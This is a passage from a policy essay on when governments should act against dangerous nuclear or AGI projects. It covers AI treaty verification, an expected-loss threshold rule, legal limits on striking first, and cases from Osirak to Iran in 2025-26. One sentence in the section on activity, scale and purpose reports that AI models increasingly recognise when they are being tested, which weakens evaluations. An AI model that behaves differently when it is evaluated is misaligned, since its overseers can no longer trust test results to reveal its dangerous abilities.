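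A nuclear missile submarine is well outside the dead zone, because it is easy to tell apart from civilian ships and has no civilian use. AI fits the description of the zone much better, but how well depends on what a treaty limits. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors can recognise today's AI chips by their large memory and specialised circuits, so an agreement about the number and location of large groups of chips might fall outside the zone. An agreement about what those chips are doing, such as a limit on training, is well inside it.

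*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines the problem of secrets more closely, beginning with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept and how much spying it would risk, not seismology. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

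Daley then imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China tell each other in advance about any training run above a certain size. Both could continue developing AI, and neither would be taken by surprise. Even this would require records of how chips were used, and those records could reveal trade or military secrets. Sharing less would leave both sides with more doubt. Better AI tools would help them detect violations but also help them deduce other secrets from the same data. Opponents at home could point to any remaining doubt and demand more access. His main claim is that solving one of these problems can make another worse.

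Nuclear inspectors have faced a smaller version of this problem. Owners of centrifuge plants wanted to keep their designs secret, so in the early 1980s a group of countries agreed on rules for brief visits, at little notice, to the halls where the centrifuges ran. Inspectors could check for signs of illicit enrichment without studying the designs. A similar compromise would be harder in a large data centre, which may hold the secrets of thousands of customers, possibly including an intelligence agency. Cryptographic proofs might solve this by confirming one fact without revealing anything else, but they are not ready.

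Daley adds that no inspection method can create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

### Activity, scale and purpose

Inspectors with access can establish that a training run took place and roughly how large it was, but seldom what it was for. The draft treaty avoids that question by treating any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Officials would only have to measure the run, whereas William Foster's test for nuclear programmes required them to weigh the surrounding facts. But a hospital group that trained a large model without permission would be in the same legal position as a secret laboratory, so the draft needs exceptions for harmless work.

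Finding out the purpose matters less for the leading AI companies, because they have already announced it. A government would learn more from knowing what a new model can do, and the model's size is only a rough guide to its abilities. Inspectors could test the model directly, but Scher notes that developers cannot yet reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Passing a test therefore cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A nuclear inspector who finds 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium knows that it could be enough for a bomb, whereas an AI inspector who finds a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP still has to find out whether the resulting model is dangerous.

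## How much certainty is enough to act

A government that has studied a builder's intent and ability, and the project's likely effects, will usually still be unsure about all of them. It has to decide anyway, because the project continues while officials look for better evidence. How sure it needs to be depends on how bad the harm would be, how much of the danger an intervention would remove, and how much harm and expense the intervention itself would cause.

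### A threshold for acting

Let p be the chance of the harm if nobody intervenes, and L the loss if it happens. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of p × L. A measure that removes a share e of the chance leaves p × (1 − e), but it also has a cost C, which the government pays whether or not the danger was real. Acting is better when

p × (1 − e) × L + C < p × L

Rearranging gives p × e × L > C, so the government should act when

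p > C / (e × L)

C has to include all the losses the measure causes. For an air strike, these include the bombs used, the people killed, and the damage from any retaliation. C also includes the benefits the project would have brought, such as electricity from a reactor or medicines from an AI system. The value of e depends on what happens after the measure succeeds. If a government closes an AI company and its engineers build the same system for a rival, e is close to zero.

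The chance p breaks down into three of the five premises:

p = chance it is meant × chance it succeeds if meant × chance it is harmful if built

The multiplication is valid even though the premises are not independent, because each later term assumes that the earlier ones hold. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule. For the nuclear project, "harmful" means that the bomb leads to a disaster such as a war, since a bomb can also sit unused.

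| | Denied nuclear project | Declared AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Meant | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Succeeds if meant | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Harmful if built | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| p | 12% | 7.6% |

Let L be 100 in both cases. A forceful measure that costs 5 and removes half the danger has a threshold of 5 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 10 per cent, which only the nuclear project meets. A milder measure that costs 1 and removes a fifth of the danger has a threshold of 1 ÷ (0.2 × 100), or 5 per cent, which both projects meet.

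Passing the threshold means only that a measure is better than doing nothing. A measure's expected gain is p × e × L − C. Against the nuclear project, this is 6 − 5 = 1 for the forceful measure and 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 for the milder one, so a government that could use only one should choose the milder. The forceful measure is better once p exceeds about 13 per cent.

The example also suggests an answer to Gooen's question about why governments react so differently to the two kinds of announcement. If the nuclear builder openly declared its aim and "meant" rose to 0.95, p would increase from 12 to 38 per cent, five times the figure for the declared AGI project. Complete certainty that the AI company was sincere would raise its p only from 7.6 to 8 per cent. Better evidence that AGI would be harmful would matter much more. If it raised that term from 0.2 to 0.3, p would be 11.4 per cent and the forceful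 measure would pass.

People who think AGI could cause human extinction will object that L should be far more than 100. If L is 200, the threshold for the forceful measure falls to 5 per cent, and the AGI project meets it without any change in p. Two officials who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether to act because they assign different values to L.

### Waiting for better evidence

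So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting. A government can also wait, which is worthwhile if it might learn something that would change its decision.

In the nuclear example, the main doubt is about intent. Acting at once with the forceful measure gains 1 on average. If the government could instead wait six months and learn for certain whether the stated intention is sincere, it would act only if it found that it was. There is a 30 per cent chance of that, in which case p becomes 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent and acting gains 20 − 5 = 15. Otherwise, the government does nothing and gains 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 on average, compared with 1 for acting at once.

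Real evidence is rarely that good, and the builder can also use the six months to protect its project. If it moved its equipment underground, reducing e from 0.5 to 0.2, acting on proof of intent would gain only 8 − 5 = 3. Waiting would then be worth 0.9, slightly less than acting immediately. Delay can also raise C, because bombing a reactor after it has started up may spread radioactive material. This gives an attacker a reason to strike before then.

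Governments can overstate how urgently they must act. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity", in which Israeli bombs could not stop its nuclear programme. His main concern was an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Israel held back, and Iran still had no known nuclear weapon 13 years later, when American aircraft attacked Fordow with much heavier bombs than Israel's. Barak's warning was reasonable about what Israel could do alone, but the danger could still be stopped after Israel's own chance had passed.

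With AGI, the most valuable evidence is about harm. If a government could learn for certain whether the system in the example would be harmful, waiting would be worth 2.8, while using the forceful measure now would lose 1.2 on average. But conclusive evidence may not exist until somebody has built the system, and by then the developer may have released it or thieves may have copied it. A modest measure that provides information, such as requiring developers to report on training, is attractive because it has some immediate value and helps the government decide whether to do more.

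### Very large losses and the one percent doctrine

As L grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero. With C at 5 and e at 0.5, the threshold is 10 per cent for a loss of 100 and 0.001 per cent for a loss of a million. If L has no limit, any chance above zero is enough to justify any measure with a finite cost. Someone could then justify such a measure by describing a terrible enough disaster, without showing that it was likely.

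Vice-President Dick Cheney came close to this position in late 2001, when officials were worried about a meeting between Osama bin Laden and retired Pakistani nuclear scientists. Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, which draws on Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, reports that Cheney called the danger a "low-probability, high-impact event" during a briefing by CIA director George Tenet. If there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind told PBS, in *The One Percent Doctrine*, that everyone in the government was then worried about a second wave of attacks.

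Cheney was right that a 1 per cent chance of such an attack deserved a response. The ABC News column *Who's Counting* adds that even a smaller chance sometimes justifies some kind of action. But a small chance doesn't justify the same action as a certainty would. With L at 100 and e at 0.5, a government should accept a cost of up to 50 to deal with a danger that is certain, but only up to 0.5 for one with a 1 per cent chance. That lower limit might allow an investigation or pressure on Pakistan, but not a war.

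The doctrine also removes the reason to gather evidence. Cheney said the matter was "not about our analysis", and a review in the London Review of Books, *Worst-Case Scenarios*, calls his method liberating because it spares officials much of that work. But an official who treats a 1 per cent threat and a 90 per cent threat alike has no way to choose between them. The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* objects that such thinking diverts time and resources from working out which threats are likely. In practice, nobody can follow the doctrine consistently. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not treat every 1 per cent threat as a certainty.

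The more basic reply is that an intervention may cause a catastrophe of its own. Let q be the chance that the measure brings about a loss as large as the one it is meant to prevent, and let C cover only the other costs. A government should then act if

(p × e − q) × L > C

When L is enormous, C hardly matters, but p × e must still be larger than q to justify acting. Suppose the danger has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, and attacking another nuclear power's data centres would halve that chance. If the attack also had a 1 per cent chance of starting an equally terrible war, it would add twice as much risk as it removed, and a larger L would strengthen the case against it.

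Early in the Cold War, people disagreed about whether to attack the Soviet Union before its nuclear arsenal grew. In 1950 the US Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Major General Orvil Anderson, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to. An attack would have started the kind of war it was supposed to prevent, but anyone who looked only at the future danger could make a strong case for it, because the Soviet arsenal was small and plainly going to grow.

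Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. Nobody can tell from the available evidence whether the chance of a particular AI disaster is one in a thousand or one in a million, yet when L is large enough, that difference determines whether intervention is justified. The three-in-a-million figure that Arthur Compton reportedly used for the chance of igniting the atmosphere was not based on any calculation. If a government takes drastic action on the basis of such numbers, its decisions will depend mostly on who supplies the estimates.

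### Older limits on striking first

International law and moral philosophy are stricter when the measure is military force. The best-known legal standard comes from a small raid in December 1837. Rebels against British rule in Canada had occupied an island in the Niagara River, and an American steamer, the *Caroline*, was carrying men and supplies to them. In a night attack that left two people dead, a British force crossed into New York, set the ship on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls.

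Britain claimed self-defence. In 1841 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, answered that Britain would have to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that even then the force must not be excessive. Lawyers now often apply his words to self-defence in general. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many commentators think this includes the older right as Webster described it. Others think a state must wait until an attack has begun.

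Kearley argues in *Raising the Caroline* that this general use is a misunderstanding. Webster was discussing an attack on the territory of a country that was at peace and had done the attacker no legal wrong. States then hardly needed a legal justification for going to war, so he had no reason to write a rule for every use of force. Commentators began treating his sentence as such a rule only after 1945.

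On the general reading, a strike against a bomb project that is years from success is plainly unlawful, since the attacker has time to deliberate and other means. On Kearley's narrower reading, Webster's standard fits a foreign AI company surprisingly well. The *Caroline* was a private vessel, and the American government had tried, mostly without success, to stop its citizens from helping the rebels. A foreign government that wanted to destroy a data centre in California would be in a similar position to the British in 1837, except that it would have much more time to try other means.

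Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, considers Webster's standard too strict but rejects preventive war. He thinks a state may strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat", which requires three conditions:

- the other side clearly intends to injure it;
- the other side's active preparations make that intention a real danger;
- waiting, or doing anything short of fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

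Walzer's example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had moved its army into Sinai, expelled the UN force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser had said that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to attack first. But Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists it could not keep mobilised for long. Diplomacy was failing, so Walzer thinks Israel was justified in striking first.

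Walzer does not count boasting by political leaders as a threat, and he counts the military preparations of an ordinary arms race only if they break an agreed limit. This gives the NPT some moral as well as legal weight, because a party that starts making a bomb has crossed a limit it accepted. An AI developer that trains a larger model has broken no comparable promise. Nor does it intend to injure anyone, so an attack on it would fail Walzer's first condition however dangerous the model was. His theory concerns enemies and provides little guidance on harmful accidents.

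A government using the threshold rule can make up for weak evidence of intent by pointing to a larger loss. Walzer does not allow this. A practical reason to side with him on the use of force is that the government making the estimate is usually the one that wants to attack. It can adjust p or L until the rule permits an attack, and others cannot easily check its figures, whereas they can see whether an army has moved or a strait has closed. If every state could attack on its own estimate of a 10 per cent chance, its rivals would have to fear such an attack and might arm in secret or strike first. That damage is part of C, but a government thinking only about the present crisis is likely to leave it out.

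The Bush administration took the opposite view in its national security strategy of September 2002, arguing that the idea of an imminent threat had to change because terrorists and hostile states could use terrible weapons without warning. The philosopher Randall Dipert partly defends preventive war. He doubts that it is always clearly illegal or that traditional just war theory absolutely forbids it, and he argues that its morality depends on how well justified the attacker's belief in the threat is. That standard is sensible, but the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that a government can feel well justified and be wrong.

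Milder measures do not have to meet a standard designed for killing people. Amodei nevertheless uses some of the same language about regulating AI. He thinks much stronger government action may eventually be warranted, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", because rules can destroy economic value, coerce people who may turn out to be right, and backfire. He also rejects the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake. These are all reasons to think C is high, and they support his caution about drastic measures. But imminence is too strict a test for mild measures, and by the time danger from AI is imminent, it could be too late to do much.

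### Syria in 2007

In the spring of 2007, Israeli intelligence officials showed the White House photographs taken inside a building in the desert of eastern Syria. The building contained a nearly finished reactor, much like the one North Korea had used to make plutonium for its bombs. Syria had not declared the reactor to the IAEA. It had no power lines and seemed poorly suited to research.

The CIA was highly confident that this was a reactor and that North Korea had helped to build it. It had only low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, because it had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a bomb. Cheney wanted the United States to destroy the reactor, and Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to do so. Bush refused and proposed instead to expose the project and use diplomacy backed by the threat of force. In his 2010 memoir,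 *Decision Points*, he recalled telling Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies declared that it had a weapons programme.

Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007. It stayed silent about the raid, partly so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would feel less pressure to retaliate, and Assad did not retaliate. Syria cleared the site and denied that the building had been a reactor. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that it very likely had been a reactor.

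The two governments had largely the same evidence. Part of the reason they chose differently is that Bush demanded something close to proof of purpose, four years after going to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. But they could also have reached different decisions by applying the same rule to the same probability. The following numbers are invented. If both put the chance of disaster at 40 per cent and thought a strike would remove 80 per cent of it, the results might have been:

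| | Loss (L) | Cost (C) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 8 | 50% |
| Israel | 100 | 20 | 25% |

A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel's existence but was a more distant danger to the United States. Israel could therefore accept greater losses from intervening than the United States and still need less certainty to act. Likewise, no single level of certainty would be right for every government worried about AI. A country that hosts the leading companies would lose far more by stopping them than a country that expects only to share the risk.

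### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The evidence that Iran was able to build a nuclear weapon was stronger than the evidence that it had decided to build one. American intelligence agencies judged in September 2024 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, but that its activities "better position it to produce one, if it so chooses", according to USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*. In March 2025 they repeated that Iran was not building one and added that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003, though he was probably under growing pressure to do so, as Tollast (2025) reported in *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb*. Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, also described increasingly open talk of nuclear weapons inside the regime and a uranium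 stockpile unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran's stockpile included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. Iran still denied wanting a bomb, although it had already done well over nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

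On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. Iran had failed since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places, according to a later agency report published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The finding did not establish that Iran was making a weapon. Israel began bombing the next day and continued until 24 June. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June.

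The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have a bomb within a year, or even a few months. When reporters reminded President Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he said she was wrong. She then said Iran could make a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to finish one. This was compatible with her testimony, which had described what Iran was doing rather than what it could do. In terms of the rule, the United States and Israel acted on a high chance that Iran would succeed if it intended to build a bomb, but Trump and his intelligence agencies gave very different estimates of the chance that it intended to.

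The strikes are hard to justify under Webster's standard, at least as lawyers now use it. Walzer's conditions give a more mixed result. Iran had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024, so its hostility went well beyond boasting. Its stockpile was a form of preparation, although its leaders had apparently not decided to build a weapon. The weakest part of the case was the claim that waiting would greatly increase the risk, since American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June. Israel also had reasons to attack then that had little to do with Iran's nuclear progress. Over the previous year, it had badly weakened Iran's air defences and Iran's Lebanese ally, Hezbollah, so an attack was likely to do Israel less harm than before. A lower C reduces the threshold, so a government may act even when the danger has hardly changed.

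The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, when the evidence of an active programme was weaker. According to Business Recorder (2026), Gabbard told the Senate in written testimony that March that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium since the 2025 strikes. Her testimony contradicted Trump's stated reasons for the war. ynet's *ואנס טען שאיראן תתפרק מגרעין במו"מ, טראמפ דילג על האזהרות* (2026), a Hebrew account of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how the intelligence chief gave warnings before the decision while Netanyahu urged Trump to take the opportunity. Trump promised the war would last six weeks, but it was still going on six months later.

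Such optimism can reverse the rule's result. If C for the forceful measure in the first example were 10 instead of 5, the threshold would be 20 per cent and the nuclear project would no longer pass. An error in C matters as much as an error in the evidence about the enemy, which governments tend to examine closely before a war.

The fighting has since stopped and restarted. The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, according to Kosmo's *Netanyahu drängt Trump zu neuen Angriffen auf den Iran* (2026), which cites the Congressional Research Service. A memorandum in June was meant to end the conflict but collapsed within weeks. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes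 that Russia and China can veto any action there. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the vote "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Outsiders now know less about Iran's nuclear material than they did before the first strikes, when inspectors visited its facilities almost daily. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not verify where the 440.9 kg was or rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). It also could no longer account for about 8,600 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that inspectors had never seen an enrichment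 plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025.

Trump said on 22 November that he was inclined to resume strikes in the new year if there was no agreement, according to JNS's *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached* (2026). Ten days later, Kosmo reports, his Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that Trump saw no need for military action at the moment because economic pressure was working. Whoever next estimates Iran's intentions will have to interpret its refusal to admit inspectors. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. That reason would apply whether or not Iran was building a bomb, so the refusal alone is weak evidence that it is building one.

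## What intervention did to nuclear programmes

The threshold rule depends partly on the cost of a measure and the share of the danger it removes. Both are hard to know in advance, and it is easy to make up figures for them. Governments have been trying to stop one another's nuclear programmes since 1942, and the results give some idea of what each kind of measure can do.

### From security guarantees to air strikes

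The mildest way to stop a nuclear weapon programme is to give the government less reason to want a bomb. An ally can promise to defend a frightened state and threaten to leave if it builds a bomb anyway, but this works only if the state depends on the ally. In the mid-1970s, South Korea was running a secret weapon programme, partly because it doubted that American troops would stay, and was buying a plutonium extraction plant from France. It cancelled the purchase in January 1976 after the United States warned that the whole alliance was at stake. Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that an ally can usually stop a weak client state by threatening to abandon it, but has to offer a strong one better protection.

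Export controls work only if the main suppliers act together and the buyer cannot make the equipment at home. In 1978, France withdrew under American pressure from a contract to build a plutonium plant in Pakistan. But Pakistan was already buying centrifuge parts from European firms, and by the late 1980s it could make a bomb from enriched uranium.

Sanctions work only against a country that relies on trade or aid and believes that giving way will end the pressure. They seem to work best as a threat. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found in 2014 that American laws of the late 1970s, which threatened to cut off aid to countries seeking bomb technology, had probably discouraged countries dependent on the United States from starting weapons programmes. Most of the countries that were sanctioned had decided to go ahead despite the threat, and the sanctions rarely stopped them.

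Sabotage requires access to the site, and it delays a programme for longer if the target cannot easily replace what it loses. Germany's wartime project relied on a single plant in occupied Norway for the heavy water its reactors needed. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942, that Allied bombing in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and that saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water away in 1944. Even without these attacks, Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Sabotage also includes killing scientists. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Horschig compiled a data set of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and found that assassination was the most common method and that attacks had become more frequent.

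To carry out air strikes, an attacker must be able to find the important sites, reach them and tolerate retaliation. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main installation to destroy, whereas Iran had about six when he was writing. Would-be attackers have often looked for a partner. Israel proposed a joint attack on Iraq to Iran in 1977, India wanted Israeli help against Pakistan in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union asked the United States for help against South Africa. None of these proposals led to a joint attack.

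### The attack on Osirak

France built the Osirak research reactor near Baghdad for Iraq and was to supply it with highly enriched uranium fuel. The reactor was subject to IAEA safeguards. Iranian aircraft slightly damaged it in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981.

Israel explained the raid to the Security Council in its *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). It said reliable sources had established that the reactor was designed to produce atomic bombs for use against Israel. It also said the reactor would start up in July or September, and that bombing it after that would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad, so Israel would have had to stand by while Iraq made its bombs. Prime Minister Menachem Begin put the likely number at three to five, according to Time's *Attack*. The letter added that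 the air force had attacked on a Sunday to spare the foreign staff and that none of them had been hurt. Fuhrmann reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Israel's letter also cited a declaration by Saddam Hussein, saying he had "clearly announced" after the Iranian raid that Iraq was building the reactor against Israel alone. British supporters of the attack quoted an Iraqi state newspaper of 4 October 1980 as further proof. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, replied to two of them in a letter from 10 Downing Street (1981) that the quotation did not exist, as people in Israel by then acknowledged. The newspaper had published an editorial saying that Israel feared the reactor and that Begin considered it a grave danger to Israel. Thatcher could also find no sign that Saddam had made the announcement Israel cited, and he had consistently called the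 programme peaceful.

So the declaration seems to have been an Israeli accusation that an Iraqi newspaper had repeated. This shows how easily a government that already believes in a threat can mistake something else for a public admission of it, though it does not prove that Saddam had peaceful aims. He did openly appeal for help in getting nuclear weapons for the Arabs, but only after the raid.

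On 19 June 1981 all 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the attack. *Resolution 487* (1981) called it a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the safeguards system, since Iraq had accepted inspections and the IAEA had found them satisfactory. It asked Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the agency and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. But it imposed no sanctions, and the CIA later described the text as a compromise that Iraq had negotiated directly with Washington. Israel suffered diplomatically but faced no military retaliation.

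### How the raid changed Iraq's effort

A State Department assessment from August 1981 concluded that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in eventually getting a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021). In June 1983, the CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) called the raid a significant setback but said it had probably left Iraq's long-range ambitions unchanged. The agency still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program".

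In the same assessment, the CIA considered how much plutonium Iraq could make if it rebuilt Osirak. By putting natural uranium into the empty positions in the core, Iraq could make about 1 kg a year, and so reach the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg in about eight years. A blanket of uranium around the core might yield up to 10 kg a year, which would reach 8 kg in about ten months. But the CIA strongly doubted that Iraq could do this without the French or the inspectors noticing, partly because it would need an abnormally large supply of French fuel.

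Drawing on Iraqi sources, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack triggered a secret weapon programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq to turn from a French reactor to enriching its own uranium, which was harder and slower. Her article, as quoted by USC Dornsife, describes Iraqi work towards a weapon before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". Afterwards Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the main research site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The programme was very inefficient, but Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it.

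If she is right, Iraq had already begun the secret work when the CIA reported in 1983 that it could see no weapon programme. After Israel destroyed a building that inspectors visited, Iraq replaced it with work that nobody outside the country was monitoring.

Defenders of the raid argue that the delay it caused was decisive. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported the view of Israeli specialists that without the attack, Osirak would by then have produced enough plutonium for nuclear weapons, and the United States would have been facing a nuclear-armed Iraq. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, afterwards thanked the commander of the Israeli air force for making the job easier. The Iraq Survey Group's 2004 findings give this view some support. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak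 Revisited* (2005), the group found that losing the reactor had compelled Iraq to pursue clandestine enrichment by the mid-1980s, a slow way to get bomb material.

The two sides disagree about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. The raid kept Iraq from having a bomb in 1991 only if Iraq would otherwise have built one within ten years, despite a disorganized effort and a reactor that French technicians and inspectors could watch. Iraq might have expelled them, but France could then have stopped supplying fuel. Braut-Hegghammer's account therefore seems more convincing, although the raid may also have made suppliers more cautious. Supporters of the Israeli view also credit the raid for some good luck. Saddam invaded Kuwait before his secret programme had succeeded, and the war and the inspections that followed ended it.

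*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief from the Belfer Center, suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the programme is. A government with little more than a research programme may find rebuilding too expensive. One that already has the technology has experts to rebuild with and officials who want to protect the investment, so an attack may hasten its decision to build a weapon. A government partway to producing its own nuclear material could respond either way. Syria, which never rebuilt the reactor it lost in 2007, fits the early stage, and Iran was near the advanced stage by 2025.

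### China before its first test

Israel could reach Osirak and destroy it in one raid. When the United States debated attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, it was far stronger than Israel, but China was also a far stronger target than Iraq. In the winter 2000–01 issue of *International Security*, William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records.

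American officials had little doubt about China's intent. Its foreign minister, Chen Yi, was often quoted as saying in 1963 that China would make the bomb even if its people had to pawn their trousers. President Kennedy was deeply worried, and Fuhrmann writes that Kennedy's officials discussed options including sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and using tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest.

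Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack. He thought China would be cautious with its bombs because American forces could destroy the country, so a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify high military risks or great political costs. He also doubted that a strike would set China back for long, since China could rebuild and the United States might not know where all the plants were. In terms of the threshold rule, he thought L was smaller than Kennedy feared, e was low and C was high.

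On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack on its nuclear sites at that time. They left open the possibility of acting with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador gave them no encouragement. Two weeks later Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that a Chinese test might be near. China exploded its first device on 16 October.

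The test showed that the planner was right to doubt American knowledge. Analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the debris showed that China had used uranium-235. An attack on the suspected plutonium plant would have missed the material for the first bomb. China did not become the reckless nuclear power that Kennedy had feared, although nobody could have been sure of that in 1964.

### North Korea from 1994 to 2006

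North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the IAEA demanded access to two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs.

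The Pentagon drew up a plan to destroy the reactor and the nearby plutonium plant with precision weapons. William Perry, then the defence secretary, was confident that the strike itself would succeed. He later said that the government had been "prepared to risk a war", according to Fuhrmann. But North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces, many within range of Seoul, and might have responded by invading. The journalist Don Oberdorfer reports that American commanders expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days of a war. In June, while President Clinton was discussing reinforcements with his advisers, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea would freeze its programme. Under a formal agreement reached in October, North Korea stopped producing plutonium at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of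 two power reactors.

The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted the reactor. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day, counting the notice it had given in 1993 towards the three months the treaty requires. It said that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons and that its nuclear activities would "at this stage" serve only peaceful purposes. The IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council, which expressed concern but took no further action. The United States was then about to invade Iraq, which had no nuclear programme and was admitting inspectors.

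North Korea stopped denying its aim on 10 February 2005, when its foreign ministry declared that the country had made nuclear weapons for self-defence. The United States, China and three other countries kept negotiating, and that September North Korea promised in principle to give up its weapons. The talks then stalled, partly over American financial measures against a bank in Macau that handled North Korean money.

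On 3 October 2006 North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear weapon. The UN Security Council urged it not to, but no country attacked to prevent the test. Six days after the announcement, North Korea exploded a device underground with a yield of less than a thousand tons of TNT. On 14 October the Council imposed sanctions but did not authorise the use of force.

A strike in 2006 would have done less good than one in 1994. North Korea had removed the plutonium from Yongbyon and could have hidden it almost anywhere, so bombing the test site would have delayed an explosion without removing the material. South Korea's government also opposed the use of force. These were good reasons for restraint, but North Korea's intent was no longer the issue. When Perry and his former assistant Ashton Carter publicly urged the US government in June 2006 to destroy a long-range North Korean missile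 on its launch pad, most of the argument that followed was about whether North Korea would retaliate against Seoul.

The best-known cases make an odd pattern:

| Case | Doubt about intent | What a strike could destroy | Expected retaliation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | Little | Only the plants that analysts had found | Conflict with a very large state | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Considerable | The main reactor | Limited | Israel attacked |
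| North Korea, 1994 | Some | The reactor and fuel | A major war | Negotiation |
| North Korea, 2006 | Almost none | Facilities, but not hidden plutonium | A major war, perhaps with nuclear weapons | Sanctions |
| Syria, 2007 | Considerable | The only known reactor | Limited | Israel attacked |

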